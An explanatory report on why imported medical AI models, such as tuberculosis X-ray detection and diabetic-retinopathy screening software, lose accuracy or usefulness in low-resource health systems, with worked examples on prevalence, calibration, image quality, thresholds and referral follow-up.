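# Predicting where imported AI models fail in low-resource health systems

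## What does it mean for an imported model to break?

Hospitals and clinics use AI models to read X-rays, photographs of the retina, heart tracings and patient records, and to estimate who has a disease or needs urgent care. Developers often build a model on data from one or a few health systems, then offer it to others. An imported model is one used outside the health systems whose data its developers built and tested it on. Many of the places that could use one are low-resource health systems, which are short of specialists, laboratory tests, equipment, connectivity or money for follow-up care. A clinic with no radiologist has more to gain from software that reads chest X-rays than a teaching hospital with twenty, but it also has fewer people who would notice wrong readings.

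An imported model breaks when it makes many more mistakes at the new site than its published results suggested. It also breaks, less obviously, when its mistakes are no more frequent than before but overwhelm follow-up care. In both cases, the software keeps running and produces scores that look much like the old ones.

### One patient, from image to treatment

Suppose a woman with a cough comes to a district clinic in a country where tuberculosis is common. A technician takes a chest X-ray, and computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores it for signs of tuberculosis, say from 0 to 100. If the score is above the clinic's chosen threshold, the clinic sends her for a sputum test. If the laboratory finds the bacteria, she starts treatment.

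An imported model can fail because the patient differs from the people in the training data. She may be younger, have HIV, or have come earlier in her illness, when there is less to see. The X-ray machine may also produce darker or less sharp images than the developers' machines did, and some software rejects poor images outright, as eye-screening programmes have found. Even a correct score may not lead to care, because the laboratory has run out of supplies or the patient cannot afford a second trip.

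Losses of that last sort can be large. *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam* reports that 79.3% of the 165,679 people whose X-ray suggested tuberculosis went on to have a test. If a model flags 90% of people with the disease, and they drop out at the same rate as everyone else, only about 71% of them will be diagnosed, and a more accurate model would not reduce the dropout.

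### Counting the mistakes

To say that a score was wrong, somebody has to know the truth, or the nearest thing to it. That is the reference standard: the test or expert judgement that a study takes as the true diagnosis, such as a sputum culture or a biopsy. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, define it as the best available method, and keep the term "gold standard" for one free of error. (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the checklist to AI.)

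A model's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both depend on how ill people are when they arrive and on which tests they have already had. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties", although manufacturers quote them as if they were.

Even if both held perfectly still, a model could become useless on moving. The person holding a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease:

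predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and let it screen 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 180 | 9 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 80 | 99 |
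| Missed | 20 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |
| Follow-up tests per case found | 1.4 | 12 |

The model is equally good in both columns, but the number of healthy people differs, and the model falsely flags 10% of them. A clinic with 100 sputum tests would run out before testing all 108 people flagged in the right-hand column, and would find only about nine patients.

Prevalence can differ this much within one programme. In the Vietnamese screening, 2.2% of people with a cough had confirmed tuberculosis, compared with 0.4% of people with no symptoms. The imaginary model above would have a predictive value of about 17% in the first group and 3.5% in the second.

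### A good AUC and a bad threshold

Papers about diagnostic models usually lead with the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model scores a random sick person above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people, not on the threshold for a positive result.

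*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows what AUC leaves out, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the paper's data. Clinicians often offer more extensive surgery when the estimate reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unneeded operations for each needed one. If every estimate were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91 because the ranking of patients would not change. But no estimate could exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the threshold for more extensive surgery. The division would ruin the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten women given a 10% risk turn out to have cancer.

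Nobody divides by 100 on purpose. A new X-ray machine can do something similar by accident. Say a clinic flags scores of 50 and over, and its new machine takes 15 points off everyone. A man with tuberculosis who would have scored 60 now scores 45 and goes home. Every other patient has dropped by the same amount, so a researcher who studied only the new machine's images would compute the same AUC as before and might well report that the model had travelled successfully. (If the clinic ran both machines and pooled the images, healthy people from the old one would start to outrank sick people from the new one, and the AUC would fall.)

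Breast screening provides real cases, all from well-funded European programmes. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes of machine. The median score was 10 on Siemens images and 3 on Philips images. At a shared threshold, the model flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% of those on Philips images. A lower threshold for Philips images raised their figure to 77.1%, so the shared threshold caused some of the gap but probably not all of it. The Philips results are uncertain because that group contained only 35 cancers, and the lower threshold flagged cancers in only four more women. The model's maker told the researchers that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which is consistent with the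 weaker results on Philips images.

Scores can drift upwards too. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model in a silent trial in London, running it on live cases without showing staff its output. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on older British data. But the threshold, which the team had set on historical images, would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team noticed this within about two weeks by monitoring the recall rate, without having to wait for biopsies, and raised the threshold.

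Sometimes a model's scores can be corrected. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) took a breast-cancer model with a threshold set on one make of scanner and tested it on three others. On a scanner used in Hungary, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (a crude summary, where zero is worthless and one is perfect) was 0.30. They then adjusted the new scores until their distribution matched the old one, without using any diagnoses, and the figure rose to 0.65. About 250 cases were enough to do this. The same correction hardly changed the figure on the other two scanners.

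### Four things that can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The term covers changes that have very little in common, and a fix for one can make another worse.

The simplest case is a change in how common the disease is. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes this prevalence shift as a change in P(Y), the distribution of diagnoses Y, while P(X|Y), how the images X look for sick and healthy people, stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold then stay the same, but predictive value and calibration change. Standard methods can correct for this if someone has measured the local prevalence.

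Input images can look different because the scanner, its settings or the patients have changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups these changes as covariate shift, meaning that P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the true chance of disease given a particular image, does not. A model can still fail under covariate shift because it has only an approximation of P(Y|X), learned from its training images. Castro and colleagues note that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation the training data lacked.

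A model's sensitivity also depends on the mix of mild and severe disease among patients. Doctors speak of spectrum bias when, as *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (2021) puts it, a test comes from study populations with "different disease spectra than the target population". For example, one model detects aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, from an electrocardiogram. Figures in *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* imply that it flagged about 94% of severe cases and 71% of moderate ones. Moderate and severe cases were about equally common, so overall sensitivity was 83%. With the same model and threshold, sensitivity would be about 90% in a clinic where four in five cases were severe, and about 76% where four in five were moderate. According to *A screening method for aortic valve disease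 based on spectral analysis*, the AUC was 0.85 both in the original study and in the later external assessment on Asian patients, even though specificity fell from 74% to 65%.

Tuberculosis screening runs into the same difficulty when it moves from the clinic to people in the community who feel well. About half of people with undiagnosed tuberculosis in the community have no symptoms, according to surveys cited in *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*. Some also have normal X-rays. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes a Canadian group with culture-confirmed asymptomatic disease, of whom 17.5% had a normal X-ray. Yet most studies of CAD accuracy either enrolled people who already had symptoms or gave symptom-free people a sputum test only if their X-ray looked suspicious, according to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided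 detection thresholds*.

Finally, the link between appearance and disease can change, so that the same image should get a different diagnosis. A shadow at the top of the lung might usually be active tuberculosis in one town and an old, healed scar in another. The definition of the disease can also change. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that use slightly different grading rules, or where trainees grade the images at one centre and senior radiologists at another. They see no clear solution without relabelling at least some of the images.

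### What shows without a diagnosis

Confirmed diagnoses are expensive, but images accumulate anyway, so it matters which of these changes a clinic could detect from images and scores alone. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared two detection methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. One checks for a change in the distribution of the model's scores. The other uses a network trained without any diagnoses to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then checks for a change in the distribution of those numbers.

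The score alarm was better at detecting a change in prevalence, as expected, since more sick people means more high scores. It was poor at detecting new equipment. With 250 mammography examinations, it caught 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all versions of the image alarm caught at least 80%.

Telling the causes apart is harder, because a new scanner can shift the scores just as a change in prevalence would. The researchers estimate the new prevalence from the scores, resample the old data to match it, and compare again. If the difference disappears, prevalence was the cause, but if the images still differ, something about them has changed as well. The method correctly identified a prevalence shift 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. Mistaking one cause for the other can lead to the wrong correction. The 2023 technique of aligning scores with the old distribution suits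 a new scanner, but in a town with twice as much disease it would lower the scores of people who are ill.

These success rates come from shifts that the researchers created by resampling public datasets, so the correct type of shift was always on the method's list. That list did not and could not include a change in the link between image and disease. Two clinics might have identical sets of X-rays with identical scores, even though most of the shadows at one clinic are scars rather than active disease, and only sputum results would reveal the difference.

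| What changes | Main effect on the model | Visible without diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Predictive value and calibration move | Often, in the scores, though a new device can look the same |
| Appearance of inputs | Scores drift away from the threshold; ranking may suffer | Usually, in the images, given a few hundred |
| Mix of mild and severe disease | Sensitivity moves | Partly; milder disease and less disease both lower the scores |
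| Link between appearance and disease | Anything can happen | No |

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Besides meeting unfamiliar conditions, a chest X-ray model may have been relying partly or entirely on something other than the lungs all along. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration, though it is now dated. It tested networks that were standard in 2018 on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, none of them poor: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. In the data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

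An algorithm can exploit a gap like that without using anything in the images. On the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, a rule that gave every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one reached an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the clear ones from the NIH, so in roughly 73% of sick–healthy pairs the sick person is at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and tie, which earns half credit and brings the total to about 0.86.

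A neural network can only use this trick if it can tell where an X-ray came from, and one trained to do so correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines and had different rates of pneumonia.

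The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on pooled images from the two. Tested on each hospital separately, where identifying the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

Zech and colleagues followed up on that suggestive pattern with an experiment. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images from both hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network relied more on which hospital an image came from when that was a better predictor of pneumonia,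 so testing it only on images from the training hospitals made it look more accurate.

The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. In two of the study's five comparisons between training hospitals and outside hospitals, the drop in performance was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the gap in prevalence came from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive. These problems don't weaken the experiment much, because the researchers set the prevalence in it themselves.

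The study also gives a real example of the prevalence problem. With thresholds set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each site, the model trained at the NIH had a positive predictive value of 1.5% there and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, even though it was slightly worse at clearing healthy patients at Mount Sinai.

Hospital habits also affect models that don't use images. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems. Later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to argue against relying on external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. Youssef and colleagues argue that passing a test at one outside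 hospital shows only that the model worked at that hospital in those months. Two hospitals with similar patients can still differ in equipment and routine, and nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are. They would have every site test the model on its own past records or in a silent trial before using it, and keep testing afterwards. Both methods need a record of what each patient turned out to have. Youssef and colleagues expect access to historical data to become the norm in healthcare, which is reasonably likely at Stanford but much less likely at a clinic that has to ration its sputum tests.

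## Why did eye-screening software struggle in some clinics and work in others?

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no noticeable symptoms until it threatens sight. Treatment works best before then, so most professional bodies recommend a yearly retinal check for everyone with diabetes. A nurse can photograph the retina, but someone with training has to grade the picture, from no retinopathy through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative, the most advanced stage. Programmes usually refer people to an eye doctor if the grade is moderate or worse, or if there are signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

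Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from a provincial hospital, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who took up to ten weeks to reply. Google built a model that could grade a photograph in less than ten minutes.

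### From stored photographs to eleven clinics

The 2019 paper tested Google's model on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's sensitivity in that test as 96.9% and its specificity as 95.6% for moderate or worse retinopathy. This was unusually good external validation, because the patients were Thai and the photographs came from the programme that would use the model. But all the photographs were gradable, meaning that enough of the retina was visible to judge it, so the test didn't show what would happen to patients whose photographs were not.

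Google then put the model into clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics over eight months. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the rejection rate in Thailand, which suggests that some clinics had far less trouble than others.

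The software also needed an internet connection, because it graded images on a remote server. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. Junsawang, Techasen and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening* that clinics in the study saw between 30 and 200 people on a screening day. At five patients an hour, 30 people would take six hours and 200 would take 40. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some clinics had to reschedule appointments when the connection failed.

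A patient whose picture the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Someone with healthy eyes could face a long journey and lose a day's pay, which particularly annoyed nurses who saw nothing wrong in the rejected picture. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. During the study, Google's researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes the change as a way to avoid needless trips and worry. The programme still needed specialists for the photographs the software could not grade.

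Some nurses liked the software. When it worked, patients got their results before they went home. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### How a fifth of images can fail while accuracy is 94.7%

The clinics that Beede and colleagues visited were part of a larger trial. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial as a success. It covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The model detected vision-threatening disease at least as well as the regional retina specialists who would otherwise have read the images. Its accuracy was 94.7%, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists, who checked every image as a precaution, had the same specificity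 but a sensitivity of 84.8%.

An imaginary clinic can show how this fits with the nurses' experience. It screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have disease that needs referral. The software rejects the photographs of 200 people and grades the rest with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Disease is equally common in the two groups, and the clinic refers everyone whose photograph the software rejects.

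| | Gradable patients only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 800 | 1,000 |
| People with the disease | 80 | 100 |
| Referred, with the disease | 72 | 92 |
| Referred, without the disease | 36 | 216 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% |
| Specificity | 95% | 76% |
| Share of referred people who have the disease | 67% | 30% |

Both columns describe the same clinic on the same day. A paper that used the first column would report an accuracy of 94.5%, but the hospital would receive the 308 people in the second, 216 of whom did not need to come. If the 200 people with rejected photographs all stayed at home, the programme would find 72 of the 100 who were ill. An accuracy figure based only on patients with gradable photographs would not show this.

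The Thai trial referred 31.5% of its patients. That figure combines referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people travelled because of a bad photograph. The trial also excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed and those already diagnosed with severe disease.

Counting images instead of patients also understates the problem. If the software rejects 20% of images at random, with one image per eye, 36% of patients will have at least one eye without a grade. If the rejections always affect both eyes of the same patients, such as those with cataracts, the figure is 20%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between. Where clinics refer anyone with an ungradable eye, this difference greatly affects how many patients the hospital receives.

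Studies commonly leave ungradable images out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of AI in low- and middle-income countries in which about 31 studies did so.

### The same model in southern India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large Indian eye-care provider, has used Google's model since 2018 to screen more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues audited the results by drawing roughly 400 photographs at random each quarter and having three American ophthalmologists grade each one. The audit covered 4,537 patients from 45 sites, a little under 1% of those screened. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, a grade that still qualified them for referral.

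It also rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in Thailand.

What differed was the procedure around the software. Aravind's staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was gradable they put in drops to widen the pupil and tried again. At the vision centres, which are small eye clinics, a technician also examined the patient and an ophthalmologist reviewed the case by video link or similar. At the hospitals an ophthalmologist examined everybody. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the software alone. (The audit drew single photographs, and staff may have followed some of the rejected ones with better ones, so fewer than 20.9% of patients may have gone home without a grade.)

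Aravind refers anyone with an ungradable eye to a doctor, and this rule mattered for people who were seriously ill. The ophthalmologists found 146 severe or proliferative cases, but four undergraded cases and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply that the model graded only about 134 of them. It apparently rejected the photographs of the other dozen, and those people reached a doctor because of the rule. A clinic without that rule would have missed them, and the published sensitivity would have been the same.

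The ophthalmologists called 596 of the photographs ungradable and the model called 947, so at least 351 of the model's rejections, more than a third, were of pictures that a specialist could read. This supports the Thai nurses' complaint. Google had set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the grades, though Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle choose its own. A lower threshold would avoid some of these rejections and send fewer healthy people to hospital, but the model would then grade worse pictures and probably make more mistakes. The model also rejected a larger share of photographs from people over 60 (32.5%) than from younger people (14.9%).

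The audit does not prove that the model works well in new settings. Google developed it partly on photographs from Indian hospitals, so it was not wholly an imported model in Tamil Nadu. The audit excluded photographs on which the three graders could not agree, and those are probably hard for software too. Most of its authors work for Google, Verily (a sister company) or Aravind. Still, very few makers of medical AI have published a similar audit, and a random sample taken over four and a half years is much better evidence than a one-off test at a chosen clinic. Google has since licensed the model to Perceptra to support about a million more screenings.

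### Several products, one cheap camera

In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) report using government money to compare commercial products in northern India before choosing one. They invited five companies. One declined, and a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The remaining three products graded retinal photographs of 250 people with diabetes, all taken with the same low-cost camera and without pupil-dilating drops. A retina-trained ophthalmologist graded the same photographs to provide the reference standard.

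The ophthalmologist found retinopathy in 27% of the gradable eyes. One product flagged 89% of eyes. The published percentages imply that it caught 130 of the 133 diseased eyes but also flagged 301 of the 351 healthy ones, a specificity of 14%. We can't tell from yes-or-no answers whether the product was unable to distinguish diseased eyes from healthy ones on that camera or just had its threshold in the wrong place. Either way, a clinic using it would refer nearly everyone, which it could do without buying the software.

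The researchers chose a product with a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 68%, so it missed 42 of the 133 diseased eyes. The FDA had asked for at least 85% sensitivity in the trial of the first such product it cleared. After the comparison, the company spent four months changing the software, adding grades of severity and macular oedema. The researchers then installed it at a community health centre in Moga district, Punjab.

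The sensitivity (99.6%) and specificity (64.7%) printed for detecting retinopathy in Moga cannot be right. Graders found the disease in 189 eyes, so a sensitivity of 99.6% would mean the software caught 188 of them, but it flagged only 124 eyes in total. The counts fit if the two labels are swapped. The software then caught 122 of the 189 diseased eyes (64.7%) and wrongly flagged two of roughly 465 healthy ones, for a total of 124. The table's two predictive values are also swapped. Duggal and colleagues attribute the apparent rise in sensitivity, from 68% to 99.6%, to the extra training, and suggest cataracts as a reason for the apparent fall in specificity. The corrected figures show neither change, and the software still missed about a third of diseased eyes. It did better on disease serious enough to refer, catching 79%, but found only nine of the 34 eyes with macular oedema.

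Google's system rejected many poor photographs, but this software graded nearly all of them. Graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes at Moga ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50 and graded the other 46. A clinic would have found it much easier to use than the Thai system, with hardly any retakes or arguments, but someone with a cloudy lens and advanced retinopathy could have been sent home with an all-clear. Staff are also less likely to notice that kind of error than Google's rejections, which annoyed people enough to prompt an investigation.

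### Trained on wide pupils, used on narrow ones

Eye drops that dilate the pupil let in more light and make photographs clearer, but they take time, and many low- and middle-income countries restrict who may give them. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022) tested a model from the Singapore Eye Research Institute that was trained on photographs of dilated eyes. The test photographs came from 20 sites across India, where field workers with little training went house to house and photographed 11,199 people with a handheld camera and no drops.

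The model caught 62.7% of the eyes with referable retinopathy, and only 29.6% of the eyes it flagged as referable actually were. It marked some of the eyes it missed as ungradable, which would also have led to a hospital referral. Even if ungradable results count as referrals, the model cleared 28% of the eyes that graders would have referred. At some sites, more than 30% of eyes were ungradable.

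A buyer would have found no warning on the product's label, because Zeiss sold the software for this camera and for undilated eyes. The buyer could have discovered the mismatch only by asking about the training photographs.

The test was somewhat unfair to the model, which saw one view of each eye while the graders had several, and Nunez do Rio and colleagues call their results a worst case. The graders also disagreed with one another quite often. But results from a later model suggest that neither the single view nor the difficulty of the photographs was the main problem. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model that researchers trained on undilated handheld photographs, also from field workers at 20 Indian sites. It reached 93.9% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity with two views of each eye, and an AUC of 0.98 with just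 the view that the Singapore model had used. These figures come from cross-validation, in which researchers test a model on held-back parts of their own data, so it would probably do worse in a new district. Even so, the gap between the two models' results is very large for such similar photographs.

Eye-screening software can still work when the only thing missing is pupil-dilating drops. In a rural Chinese county, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, found that a Chinese product's sensitivity was 91.4% in dilated eyes and 87.4% in undilated ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The patients were 67 on average, older than those at Aravind, yet the researchers had to discard only 3% of eyes for poor image quality. Staff at the township health centres followed a fixed procedure, and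 an ophthalmologist there gave drops to most people. Even so, sensitivity fell to 81% in eyes with severe internal clouding, and the accuracy figures exclude another 99 people who never completed the photographs.

### Between the referral and the treatment

The programme at Moga referred 64 people to an ophthalmologist. A month later, the researchers phoned each of them up to three times and reached 28, of whom nine (about a third) had gone to one. Attendance among all 64 was therefore at least 14%, and would have been 70% if the 36 people the researchers didn't reach had all gone too.

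Five people had gone to places that offered no eye care. Of the 19 who answered and had not gone anywhere, 11 said it was harvest season. Others had nobody to go with them or depended on relatives for money.

Suppose the true attendance was about a third. The software caught 79% of referable disease, so about a quarter of the people who needed an eye doctor would have sought one. A perfect model would have raised that share to a third, while doubling attendance with the same software would have raised it to about half.

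An instant result can make patients more likely to attend a referral appointment. In Rwanda, 51.5% of people attended when an AI-supported reading told them of their referral at once, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. This is one of the better arguments for the technology, but it depends on the software accepting the photograph and the upload finishing before the patient has to leave, and both were problems in Thailand. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the Thai trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) call the benefit for attendance there "implied but unproven" and point out that specialists may not have room for the extra patients.

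### What a day at the clinic would have revealed

Several of these problems could have been found without any confirmed diagnoses. Someone could have taken the camera and software to the clinic on an ordinary working day, had the usual staff photograph the usual patients, and counted the rejections. Fifty patients would be enough to tell a 5% rejection rate from a 25% one.

| Site fact | One-day check | What happened where it was wrong |
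|---|---|---|
| Light | Take photographs in the room that staff will use, then again with the windows covered | Light and power problems left 26% of images ungradable in the Punjab programme |
| Camera and pupils | Ask the maker which cameras took the training photographs, and whether the eyes were dilated | The Singapore model caught 62.7% of referable disease in undilated eyes |
| Operator | Have the person who will do the job work at normal speed | Hurried photography contributed to the Thai rejections |
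| Connection | Upload a full morning's images at the busiest hour | One Thai clinic screened ten patients in two hours |
| Ungradable images | Ask where these patients go, and who pays for the journey | Thai patients had to visit another clinic on another day |

Some of the repairs were cheap. In Punjab, the researchers sealed the windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened naturally, and fixed problems with the power supply and seating. The share of gradable images rose to 95.6%. Training took longer. The optometrists had 15 days of training before they started, but in the first month at Moga, the software and the graders still agreed on who had retinopathy no better than chance. By the fifth month, they agreed fairly well. Duggal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better photographs. A one-day visit at the start would have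 made the clinic's prospects look worse than they were, which is a reason to repeat such visits.

Retaking a poor photograph takes even less effort. A Chinese system called DeepDR tells the operator immediately whether a photograph is good enough. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* reports that in a test on 1,294 people over 65, 28.7% of the first photographs were inadequate, but 71.6% of the second attempts at those pictures succeeded. That left about 8% without a usable image. The Thai system also judged image quality, but a queue of patients and a slow connection made retakes much harder for the nurse.

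Counting each day's positive results can also reveal some failures. No clinic expects nine in ten of its diabetic patients' eyes to have retinopathy, so staff would have noticed a problem on the first day with the product that flagged 89% of eyes in the Indian comparison. The count would not have exposed the third product in that comparison, which accepted 94% of the photographs and flagged 26% of eyes, almost exactly the proportion that had the disease. Many of the eyes it flagged did not have retinopathy, and its sensitivity was about 60%. The researchers could discover this only because an ophthalmologist had graded the same photographs.

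## Why does the same tuberculosis score mean different things in different places?

A programme that screens thousands of people for tuberculosis can rarely afford a laboratory test for each of them. The usual test, Xpert, looks for the bacterium's genetic material in sputum. Each test costs about US$13, according to the World Health Organization's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Staff collect sputum only from people who score above the CAD threshold, so the threshold limits how many laboratory tests are done.

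*Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module from the UN-hosted Stop TB Partnership, illustrates the ration with 15 imaginary people, three of whom have tuberculosis.

| Threshold | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 35 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Finding the first case takes one test, and lowering the threshold far enough to find the third takes four more tests. A programme with seven tests would set the threshold at 35, and a programme with three would set it at 50, even though both have the same software and the same patients.

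Makers scale their scores differently, and the chance of tuberculosis at a given score also depends on who is being X-rayed, so a score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of disease. WHO therefore advises programmes not to use one threshold everywhere.

### Twelve products on the same X-rays

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 commercial products on the X-rays of 774 people from a national survey in South Africa, where tuberculosis and HIV are both common. Sputum culture or Xpert had confirmed tuberculosis in 258 of them. The products' makers had not seen any of the images before the test.

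The AUC ranged from 0.90 for the best product to below 0.8 for the worst three. The thresholds varied far more. This table shows six of the products:

| Product | AUC | Threshold that catches about 90% of cases | Specificity at that threshold | Sensitivity at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.90 | 0.07 | 68% | 80% |
| Nexus | 0.90 | 0.48 | 67% | 89% |
| qXR | 0.88 | 0.18 | 62% | 81% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 63% | 86% |
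| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 0.03 (3 out of 100) | 56% | 64% |
| XrayAME | Below 0.8 | 0.02 | 37% | Below 50% |

Lunit and Nexus rank patients about equally well, but Lunit's scores are much lower. A programme that switched from Nexus to Lunit and kept its threshold at 0.5 would therefore miss 20% of cases instead of 11%.

Real differences in quality between products change the laboratory's workload. Qin and colleagues modelled a population of 9,000 people, 2% of whom had tuberculosis. In such a population, with thresholds set to catch as close to 90% of cases as each product allowed, Lunit would send about 3,000 people for a test and find 162 of the 180 cases. RADIFY, the weakest product, would send about 6,100 and find 149. If the laboratory could test only 900 people, Lunit would need a higher threshold but would still find about 135 cases. The lower threshold would therefore find about 26 more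 cases but require about 2,100 more tests, or about 80 for each extra case.

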